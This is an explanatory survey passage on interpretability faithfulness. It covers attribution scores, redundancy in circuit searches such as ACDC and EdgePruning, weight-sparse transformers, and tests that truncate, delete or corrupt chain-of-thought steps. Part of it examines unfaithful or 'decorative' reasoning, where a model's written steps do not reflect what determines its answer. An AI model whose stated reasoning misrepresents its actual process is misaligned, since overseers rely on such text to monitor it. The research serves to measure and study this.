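Combining frozen normalisation with divided gradients produces nearly all of the improvement. The higher temperature, which is the only change aimed at duplicates in attention, adds about 0.01 to each score. It worsened Qwen-2.5 1.5B's scores on average. The team could not establish why, but they noticed that this model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the others'. Without that model, the gain is 0.02 for comprehensiveness and 0.03 for sufficiency.

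GIM's good scores are therefore weak evidence that correcting for attention self-repair makes explanations more faithful. Edin and colleagues concede that they cannot show this, because changing the temperature also affects the gradients in other ways. They also chose the temperature based on its results on two of the datasets with one of the Gemma models, so tuning may explain part of the small gain.

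### Judging the correction by removal scores

The removal tests are cumulative, so they eventually remove both duplicates. Using their scores to grade a correction for self-repair is therefore less circular than it seems, even though self-repair distorts those scores.

In the A-or-B model, single removal cannot separate A and B from C, the input that the model ignores. Cumulative removal can:

| Ranking | Fall after each deletion | Average |
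|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| A, C, B | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| C, A, B | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |

A method that credits both duplicates scores twice as high as one that credits only the first. If GIM does correct for redundancy, that can raise its cumulative comprehensiveness score. All these comparisons are between methods on the same model, so differences in the scores each model can reach matter less.

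The test still gives no credit for finding A alone, since the last two rankings tie. It also cannot distinguish a duplicate that was in use from an idle backup. By Edin and colleagues' standard it should, because they credit both causes when two act at once, but not a component that starts to contribute only after an ablation.

Suppose B is a backup that stays off while A is on. Every deletion has the same effect as before, so under cumulative removal the ranking A, B, C still scores 0.67 and A, C, B still scores 0.33. The ranking that puts B second scores higher even though B contributed no more than C to the original output.

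Attention can also contain such backups. A position with almost no attention weight may hold the same value as the two duplicates, and it will receive all the weight once both are removed.

### A method trained on the test

Researchers also use cumulative tests to compare methods for finding circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the rest with their values from a contrasting input, and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains. Its main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of this measure as the circuit grows from 0.1 per cent of the components to all of them. Edin and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results for GIM on this benchmark.

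In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) then trained a ranking on almost exactly this task. Each training step picks a random circuit size, partly replaces the components ranked too low to be included, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. Their method leads the benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and beat GIM in their own comparison.

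A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the chosen components, on average, favour the right answer several times more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen when the ranking leaves out components that work against that answer, such as the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2. Arora and colleagues note that very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. They add that large circuits dominate the score, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because the circuit eventually includes every component.

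A companion score measures how far the circuit is from the full model, so lower is better. GIM averages 0.07, level with the best version of integrated gradients and just ahead of plain attribution patching at 0.08. Edin and colleagues consider the measure flawed because it penalises a method for correctly identifying components with negative contributions. That objection is fair when the score is used to test rankings. But if the circuit is presented as a description of what the model did, leaving out those components is an error, and a score that improves when they are missing is measuring something other than faithfulness.

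### When single removal is the standard

GIM does much worse when its scores are compared with the effects of single removals. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, replaced attention heads one at a time and checked how well several gradient methods predicted the effects. They measured error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of those effects. On GPT-2's name-completion task, the error was 18 per cent for plain attribution patching and 55 per cent for GIM. GIM was significantly worse on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The exception was a number-comparison task in GPT-2, where its error was slightly lower but it was still worse at identifying the most important heads.

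Zhang and Wang do not think this refutes GIM, because predicting the effect of one component and finding a faithful circuit are different goals. A method that credits redundant components should disagree with removing components one at a time, which gives them little or no credit. But an inaccurate method would disagree too, and we cannot tell the two apart from the size of the error. GIM also halves many gradients, so it may get the size of an effect wrong even without redundancy.

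Conversely, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) cautions that accurate estimates of single effects do not guarantee a circuit that stays faithful when many components are replaced together. In the three-position example, perfect predictions of the effect of removing each position alone would all be zero, which would not show that the first two positions supply the whole output.

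## Circuit searches when either of two paths is enough

Tracing a circuit by hand, as Wang and colleagues did for name completion, is slow, so researchers have automated it. Most automated searches choose what belongs in a circuit by ablating connections or estimating the effect of ablating them. Redundancy can therefore distort the circuit a search finds, before anyone scores it.

### Pruning a network edge by edge

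A circuit search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Edges connect each node to the later nodes that read its output. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 edges. The search also needs pairs of prompts, a normal one and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. For name completion, the corrupted prompt might replace the second "John" with "Alice".

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three common methods. ACDC is a greedy search that starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If they change by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently discards the edge and goes on to the next.

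Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster. It applies attribution patching to every edge at once, with all other edges intact, and keeps the highest-ranked edges. EdgePruning gives each edge an adjustable switch and trains all the switches together to keep the output the same with as few edges as possible.

### Noising and denoising

These methods usually rely on noising, which corrupts one part of a run on the normal prompt to test whether that part is necessary for the output. Denoising restores one part of a run on the corrupted prompt to its normal value, to test whether that part is enough to recover the output.

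Chen, Yang and colleagues built a toy transformer to show how the two differ. Two attention heads, A and B, feed one unit, which combines their outputs as an OR gate, an AND gate or an ADDER gate (a plain sum). In the OR and AND versions, each head supplies 1. In the ADDER version, A supplies 1 and B supplies 1.5. Corrupting a head sets its contribution to 0.

| Gate | Normal run | Normal run, A corrupted (noising) | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, A restored (denoising) |
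|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Noising misses A in the OR gate, but restoring A to the corrupted run (denoising) switches the output back on. In the AND gate, corrupting A switches the output off, but restoring A alone does not switch it back on because B is still corrupted. Both methods detect the inputs of an ADDER gate.

### The smallest faithful circuit

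A greedy search keeps one of the OR gate's two inputs, A and B. When ACDC corrupts A, nothing changes, so it discards A. When it then corrupts B, the output switches off, so it keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A.

EdgePruning also keeps one of the two, and which one depends on the initial settings of its switches. One branch is enough to produce the output, and adding the second would make the circuit larger without making it more accurate. EAP keeps neither, because it estimates each edge's effect with the other intact.

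Chen, Yang and colleagues derive a general rule from this. The smallest circuit that achieves the best possible faithfulness, by reproducing the model's output on its own, contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate.

One way to measure completeness is to remove the circuit from the model and check how far the output changes, which is simpler than Wang and colleagues' comparison over many subsets. The smallest circuit that does best on this test has every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

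A search that rewards small, faithful circuits will therefore tend to return circuits that score badly in tests that remove them from the model. The low score is fair if the search returns only path A and the researcher presents it as the whole mechanism.

### Searching in both directions

As a remedy, Chen, Yang and colleagues propose scoring each edge by its noising and denoising effects together. They also run the two searches separately to classify the edges. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising count as OR edges, and those found by both count as ADDER edges.

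This sorting works only if the two searches keep about the same number of edges. The paper's analysis also implies that the sorting would mislabel one edge of each OR gate as an ADDER edge, because a greedy noising search keeps that edge and denoising finds it too.

They tested the combined search on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, especially with EAP. The combined search was also more consistent. They extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. The table shows how much the combined search reduced the average disagreement on name completion.

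| Edges in each circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

These gains are modest, since two circuits of 1,000 edges can differ by as many as 2,000. Overall, the combined circuits were not significantly more faithful than the noising ones, and the team concedes that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. But their theory predicts this result for ACDC and EdgePruning, because if one branch of an OR gate is enough for full faithfulness, adding the other cannot improve it.

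The gates that the method found in the name-completion circuit make sense, because OR gates almost always combined heads that do the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates combined heads with different jobs. ACDC found about equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EdgePruning found far more ADDER edges, so we can't use either count to tell how common redundancy is.

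Denoising should also give different results for duplicates and idle backups. It restores a component's value from the normal run, and a backup head that wrote almost nothing in that run has almost nothing to restore. Conditional co-ablation can find such a head because it removes the main heads first.

### Many circuits for one task

Two searches can find circuits that differ by far more than a few OR edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 that could complete names with every other edge set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each ranked the right name higher every time. They shared only 96 edges, 4.1 per cent of their combined edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

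Removing either circuit cut the model's accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, although more than nine-tenths of the other circuit was still in place. The two circuits look like a large OR gate, but in an OR gate the surviving circuit would have kept the answer right. The search had trained each circuit partly to make its removal harmful, so it may have favoured edges that both circuits need. Whatever the reason, both circuits pass the removal test, so a task can have many valid circuits without any of them getting a poor removal score.

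Twenty searches for name-completion circuits produced circuits averaging 929 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. Yet those 11 edges alone still gave the right name more than 90 per cent of the time, which suggests that their importance is not negligible, as supposed.

Three of the 11 circuits reached 86.7 per cent alone. They run from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which works against the correct name in the intact model. With everything else set to zero, it may suppress the repeated name more than the name that appears once, which would give the right answer by a different method from the intact model's. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, are already active in normal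 operation, but success in isolation is weak evidence that they are.

With any one of the same three edges removed from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or higher, so a search that tested each edge separately would have rated all three as almost worthless. With any two removed, accuracy fell to about 31 per cent, meaning the model usually preferred the wrong name. This pattern is strange for three links in a chain, because cutting one link should disable the whole chain. It suggests that other routes are involved.

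Accuracy is also a lenient standard, because a circuit counts as correct whenever the right name is ahead by any amount. Fewer circuits qualify when they have to reproduce more of the model's output. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran EdgePruning with a loss based only on the task's answer, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent. With a loss based on the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair overlapped by 34 per cent.

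*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives further reason to think that circuits can look more different than they are. The task was to repeat a sequence of tokens drawn from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixed control set. The team ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only in one band's circuits also helped with the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also returned different edges. The team attributes this to greedy pruning. When a model can do without any one of several edges but not all of them, pruning has to keep some, and small differences in the input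 can determine which.

The same tests could detect a real difference. The team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the search found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

The team also found that a common shortcut makes circuits look more faithful than they are. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit, not just the edges the search selected. The extra edges raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit can pass the test.

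### Zero ablation and resampling

The choice of replacement value can also make a model appear to have more alternative circuits for a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC on name completion several times, changing only the order in which it tested the heads. With values from corrupted prompts, 29 per cent of the edges found in at least one run appeared in every run (174 of 608). With zero ablation, only 4 per cent did (302 of 6,951).

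Yavuz's test on capital cities suggests one reason zero ablation produces larger circuits. The 12 neurons that mattered under zeroing but not under resampling typically varied by only 0.12 between questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed but contained no detectable information about the particular question. A search based on zero ablation would tend to include such neurons, while one based on resampling would leave them out.

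The usual checks did not reveal this. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and zeroing the selected group also lowered the margin on ten new questions. But the two methods sometimes agree. On Yavuz's two-step questions, such as the one about *The Lion King*, zeroing the neurons selected by zero ablation did about as much damage as resampling them.

The results on those two-step questions also suggest that some alternative sets of neurons exist because the model is unsure. Disturbing all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases. Two separate subsets could each flip it in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This finding is tentative because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data. It is plausible, though, because a smaller margin is easier to overturn, so more groups of neurons can do it.

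### A redundancy ratio below one

Biology offers an apparently more direct measurement. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. The components were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into a large number of mostly inactive patterns, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Kendiukhov's redundancy ratio is

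ratio = effect of ablating the features together / sum of their separate effects

For 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, the median ratio of joint damage to the sum of separate effects was 0.74, and no pair did more damage than that sum. Kendiukhov then tested eight triples in 200 cells each. The seven triples from a single pathway had a mean ratio of 0.59, and the one that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1 per cent were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and only seven were clearly larger.

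Kendiukhov takes this as evidence of massive redundancy, but the gates suggest another reading.

| Case | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| ADDER gate with equal inputs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AND gate | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 small's name-movers and backups | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Redundancy that hides a component from single removals pushes this ratio above 1. A ratio of 0.74 means that removing one feature already does much of the damage, as in an AND gate or a chain where one feature feeds the next. An AND gate needs several features at once and has a ratio of 0.5, which contradicts Kendiukhov's argument that the lack of larger joint effects rules out such gates.

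Chains are a likely explanation, because the features in each triple came from layers 0, 5 and 11. In an earlier paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated 120 Geneformer features one at a time. About 80 per cent of the substantial effects were decreases in the activity of later features, which Kendiukhov interpreted as a sign that the features carry necessary rather than redundant information. One feature for DNA metabolism in layer 5 strongly supported similar features in layers 6 and 10. If a triple contains such a chain, ablating its first feature also weakens the others, so adding their separate effects counts some of the damage more than once.

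Kendiukhov's use of Cohen's d to measure effects may also lower the ratio. Cohen's d divides a change by the variation between cells, and these values need not add up even when two features act independently. The ratio also describes effects on other features in the last layer, not on Geneformer's predictions. On this evidence, removing one feature at a time from Geneformer is more likely to exaggerate a feature's importance than to hide it.

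### A search for a second animacy circuit

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* gives the clearest evidence against widespread redundancy. The researchers gave GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should be followed by a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should be followed by a thing. In each model, a circuit containing 2 to 13 per cent of the connections reproduced at least 85 per cent of the difference between the two prompts.

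Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections left at most 6 per cent of that difference in any model. Ablating the most damaging of more than a hundred other sets of 20 highly ranked connections still left 58 per cent. When the researchers deleted the whole circuit and searched again, the best circuit they found recovered less than 0.05 per cent. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best circuit they found recovered between 2 and 6 per cent.

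In these models, the removal score is consistent with the explanation, and no compact backup makes up for what was removed. A circuit found by a search is not necessarily one of many equivalent routes.

The task may have made a backup path less likely, because the two prompts differ only in the verb and so all the evidence enters the model at one word. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and a second path might well need it too. A film review that states its verdict several times gives a model more chances to build separate paths. Ablating 20 connections at once also cannot show whether any of those 20 duplicate each other.

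### Circuits made small by training

Researchers can train a model to have small circuits instead of searching for one in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places.

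They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they mean-ablated as many nodes as possible while keeping the model's error at a fixed low level. These nodes were much smaller than whole heads or layers, down to single neurons. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

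A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability. For the same total number of weights, a sparser model is less capable. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

They checked that each circuit could do its task with everything else mean-ablated, and that ablating the circuit severely damaged performance. Their main results do not separately measure how well sparse and dense models withstand ablation in general. That measurement would be useful because sparse training discourages a model from spreading one concept over several channels. Relying on fewer channels should raise removal scores even if the explanations are no more accurate.

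Duplicate paths probably do not explain the 16-fold difference in circuit size. A search for the smallest circuit keeps only one branch of each OR gate, so spare copies would not make the dense model's circuits larger. Dense models more likely need larger circuits because they spread each computation over many small contributions, all of which the circuit has to include.

Sparse training did not remove all redundancy either. When Gao and colleagues studied how a model counts nested brackets, they deleted a few apparently redundant parts by hand and scaled up the remaining ones to compensate. They considered this harmless but warned that merging parts like this can hide other functions.

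They also tested the bracket circuit without ablating anything. According to their explanation, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The unpruned model did make this mistake. This successful prediction supports the explanation regardless of how well the model withstands ablation.

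Later papers differ on how far to trust these circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reproduces the main results and presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the model's computations. Gao and colleagues had already cautioned that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. If the replication is right, a small, readable circuit can do the task alone without reflecting how the full model does it.

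## Reasoning models with their written steps removed

A chain of thought differs from a word ranking or a circuit because the model writes it, and each new token depends on the text before it. When experimenters cut or alter this text, redundancy can hide the effect, either because the text states the same point several times or because the model can answer from the question alone.

### Cutting the reasoning short

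In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning per question. In one test, they cut the reasoning off before the first sentence, or after each sentence in turn, and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

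If the answer stayed the same, they took this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler score, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. On addition problems, agreement rose with model size and was higher for easier sums. They concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

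They also warned against reading too much into such tests, writing that reasoning can be post-hoc and still be faithful. A person who already knows the answer to a sum can still correctly describe how they get it. They had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning, so they could not check the scores against it. They suspected that the model relied most on its written reasoning when it could not do the task without it, which would make the score partly a measure of ability.

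### Accuracy puts a floor under agreement

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of questions right without written reasoning and 95 per cent right with it. It is wrong on 10 per cent in the first condition and 5 per cent in the second, so at most 15 per cent of questions have a wrong answer in either. On the other 85 per cent, both answers are right and therefore the same. For accuracies p and q, the rule is

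agreement ≥ p + q − 1

This holds however faithful the reasoning is. The table applies it to the tasks that Lanham and colleagues used, with their rounded accuracies. The truncation score is the area above the curve of matching answers. A score of 0 means that truncating the reasoning never changed an answer, and a higher score counts as more faithful.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Lowest possible agreement | Truncation score |
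|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28% | 43% | 0% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | 0% | 0.26 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 39% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | 37% | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 22% | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 66% | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge | 88% | 90% | 78% | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy | 96% | 96% | 92% | 0.02 |

On ARC Easy, the answer can change on at most 8 per cent of questions, so no explanation could earn a good score there. This kind of limit does not explain every low score, because on OpenBookQA up to a third of the answers could have changed and fewer than a tenth did. LogiQA has the second-highest truncation score, although reasoning improved accuracy there by only about one point, so the score does not simply measure how much reasoning helps.

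Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2, and a version of Pythia tuned on human preferences. In Llama 2, agreement rose with size, as in the original study. The Pythia models reproduced the full pattern, with high agreement in the smallest and largest models and a dip between them, but the dip came at about 1 billion parameters rather than 13 billion.

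The smallest models agreed with themselves largely because they favoured one letter. A model that answers "A" to everything will answer "A" with or without reasoning. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing:

normalised score = agreement with and without reasoning / agreement after shuffling the options

The divisor is how often the model, without reasoning, picks the same letter when the options appear in a different order. A straight line based on accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the score before the correction (R² = 0.025) and 74 per cent after it (R² = 0.740). They advise against using the score to measure faithfulness, because a model's explanations would appear to get worse whenever it became better at a task.

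Some of that correlation comes from the correction itself. A model that always answers "A" has a rate of 100 per cent in both the numerator and the denominator, so its normalised score is 1. A model that always finds the right answer among four options also agrees with itself 100 per cent of the time, but shuffling the options moves the right answer, so it then picks the same letter only a quarter of the time. Its normalised score is 4. The division raises the scores of accurate models most, so 0.740 probably overstates how closely agreement follows accuracy. The argument from the floor of p + q − 1 is more secure because it needs no correction.

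### Deleting one step at a time

Reasoning models write dozens or hundreds of steps before answering, and developers usually train them to do this by rewarding correct answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,880 correct maths solutions from four such models. GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH-500 of competition problems.

In one test, a step counted as critical if deleting it alone changed the answer. In the other, the solution was cut off after the first step, then after the second, and so on, and the model had to answer immediately each time. Everything after the earliest cut that gave the right answer counted as redundant.

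| Model | Critical steps, GSM8K | Critical steps, MATH-500 | Redundant ending, GSM8K | Redundant ending, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 78% | 69% |
| QwQ-32B | 3.0% | 0.1% | 93% | 91% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 4.4% | 0.5% | 68% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 8.9% | 0.2% | 91% | 91% |

At most 8.9 per cent of single steps were critical. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-7B needed the first 39 per cent of its steps on average, more than any other model, yet only 0.5 per cent of its steps were critical on their own. As with duplicate information in attention, removing steps cumulatively reveals a dependence that removing them one at a time misses.

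Deleting a step from a finished solution also leaves its result in the later steps. Suppose one step calculates that 24 boxes of 30 eggs hold 720 eggs, and the next adds 5 to 720. Deleting the first step leaves 720 in the second, so the first step's removal score is zero, even though it may have been essential to writing the solution. Because the later text is held fixed, this test measures something close to a step's direct effect. Lanham and colleagues' mistake test comes closer to measuring the total effect, because the model rewrites everything after the altered sentence.

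The percentage of steps that are critical also depends on the solution's length. One critical step makes up 10 per cent of a ten-step solution but less than 2 per cent of a 62-step solution, the average length for Qwen3 on MATH-500. Zhai and colleagues say this is why three of the four models had a lower percentage of critical steps on the harder problems.

The redundant endings are hard to interpret because the earliest cut comes after step one, so a model that needs no written reasoning looks the same as one whose first step contains the solution. When GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, had to answer from the same openings, the redundant share of Qwen3's MATH-500 solutions fell from 91 to 31 per cent. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from text in its own style. It may also be better at solving the rest of the problem itself.

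The redundant share fell as problems became harder, but was still between 46 and 85 per cent at the highest difficulty level. Zhai and colleagues attribute the redundancy to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length, and offer a proof that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal under such a reward. The proof appears to have a gap. In their mathematical model, a problem needs K successful advances, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. A strategy that stops after K successes will always solve the problem, after a finite average of K/p attempts, so although the reward does not penalise extra text, a strategy can be optimal without it.

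### "Decorative" reasoning and a bound on redundancy

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied step deletion to 16 models on up to six tasks each. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that recover the answer when shown alone. They combine the two:

step score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A redundant model scores badly on both factors. If either of two sentences is enough for the answer, as in the A-or-B example, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1. High sufficiency counts against the model here, although it counts in the explanation's favour in the usual tests of word rankings.

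On film reviews, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1 per cent and a sufficiency of 98.2 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. Only 1.4 per cent of sentences in Kimi-K2.5's maths reasoning were necessary, but they classify it as "scaffolding" because writing it out raised accuracy from 2 to 96 per cent. Since Kimi's accuracy depends on the reasoning as a whole, its low necessity cannot mean that the text has no effect.

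Both tests keep the original question in the prompt. When the prompt shows one sentence of reasoning about a film review, it also includes the review, and a capable model can tell that "very, very slow" is a complaint without reading that sentence. So high sufficiency may show only that the task is easy.

Basu and Chakraborty concede that a model which really reasons by several routes would look decorative under their test, but they try to rule this out with a bound. If a model has k independent routes, each enough for the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them. Necessity should therefore be at most 1/k, so k is at most 1/necessity. GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews is 0.001, so 1/necessity is 1,000. They conclude that the model would need at least 1,000 separate routes to a simple verdict, which is absurd, so they reject redundancy as an explanation.

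But the bound's figure of 1,000 routes is a maximum. Two routes are enough to produce a necessity of zero, so a necessity of 0.1 per cent is compatible with quite ordinary redundancy.

One of their own experiments suggests that redundancy matters. They wrote artificial reviews with either a single cue or conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three models that they had classed as decorative, necessity was 3 to 18 per cent with a single cue and 28 to 35 per cent with conflicting cues. Sentences of reasoning about a single cue are likely to repeat each other, whereas removing a sentence about conflicting cues can change the model's answer.

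The high scores also need checking. OpenAI's o4-mini scored as the most faithful model, with a necessity of 88.3 per cent and a sufficiency of 1.6 per cent on film reviews. There are only two possible answers, so random guessing would match the original about half the time. It is hard to see why a model shown the review and a sentence of its own reasoning would do so much worse. Perhaps many replies contained no answer that the scoring program could read, which would count as a changed answer. The program had earlier misread answers on news topics, and correcting this lowered Claude Opus's necessity on that task from 73 to 3.5 per cent.

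This weakens the paper's main claim, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes written steps matter. The DeepSeek-R1 models support it better, with necessity above 90 per cent on maths. The paper uses Grok-4's reasoning mode as a comparison without such training, but xAI has not disclosed how it trained the model, and Basu and Chakraborty classified it by its behaviour.

### Harder questions and corrupted steps

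A model should depend more on its written reasoning when it finds a question hard. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested this using questions that a model had answered correctly. They put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model then answered incorrectly. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

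| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy on these three datasets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent, so errors carried through more often where the model was less accurate. In the main experiment, only GSM8K had altered numbers and operators, so the kind of error differed between datasets. Jia and Mu therefore also altered numbers in a difficult arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, and 64.5 per cent of those errors carried through. Within MMLU, where the format is constant, the share of errors that carried through also varied with difficulty, from 7.5 per cent for high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent for global facts.

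The BIG-Bench Hard figures are probably too high. On a random sample, two human annotators found that 24 per cent of errors had carried through, compared with 44 per cent under the automatic labels. The order of the datasets did not change, with 15 per cent for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only reasoning model of the three, breaks the pattern. It followed fewer errors overall, and fewer on MMLU than on GSM8K, though Jia and Mu note that their filtering left an unusual mix of its MMLU answers. They attribute the low rates to self-checking learned in training. A model that corrects a wrong number has used the text, but it gives the same final answer as a model that ignored the text. A test based only on final answers will score both as independent of their reasoning.

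The two are hard to tell apart by reading the continuations. Jia and Mu asked a language model to sort the continuations that had not followed the error, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 per cent across four versions of the instructions. Jia and Mu also accept that a model can ignore a corrupted step and still reason faithfully, because it may have a reliable internal method that its original text described correctly.

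Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of steps without deleting or corrupting them. At each point in a solution, they let the model finish 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change in that proportion when the step is included. In one geometry solution, a step that looked for an error in the coordinates of a point raised the proportion from about 52 to 94 per cent, while a similar-sounding check elsewhere had no effect.

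Steps with a clear effect were rare, but almost every solution to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, had at least one. Solutions to easier problems were less likely to have any. Du and colleagues point out that a step can have low importance because it contains nothing useful or because the answer is overdetermined. Resampling removes the problem of odd inputs but not redundancy.

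The same ambiguity affects one of their main conclusions. When they turned on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-1.7B, which makes it write much longer reasoning, the share of solutions in which the model was likely to finish correctly from every point, including the first, rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Du and colleagues infer that more of the problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the model writes out the rest of its reasoning in each of the 50 continuations, so a model that had not yet solved the problem, but could reliably work it out in writing, would produce the same result.

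### Scores compared with human labels

FaithCoT-Bench is a public collection of chains of thought that human annotators labelled faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used it to check a step-removal score, the average change in the probability of the answer when one step is deleted. Their sample had 633 chains of thought from two small open models. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 0.5 is chance.

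| Answers included | Probability |
|---|---|
| All | 0.349 |
| Correct answers only | 0.333 |
| Wrong answers only | 0.470 |

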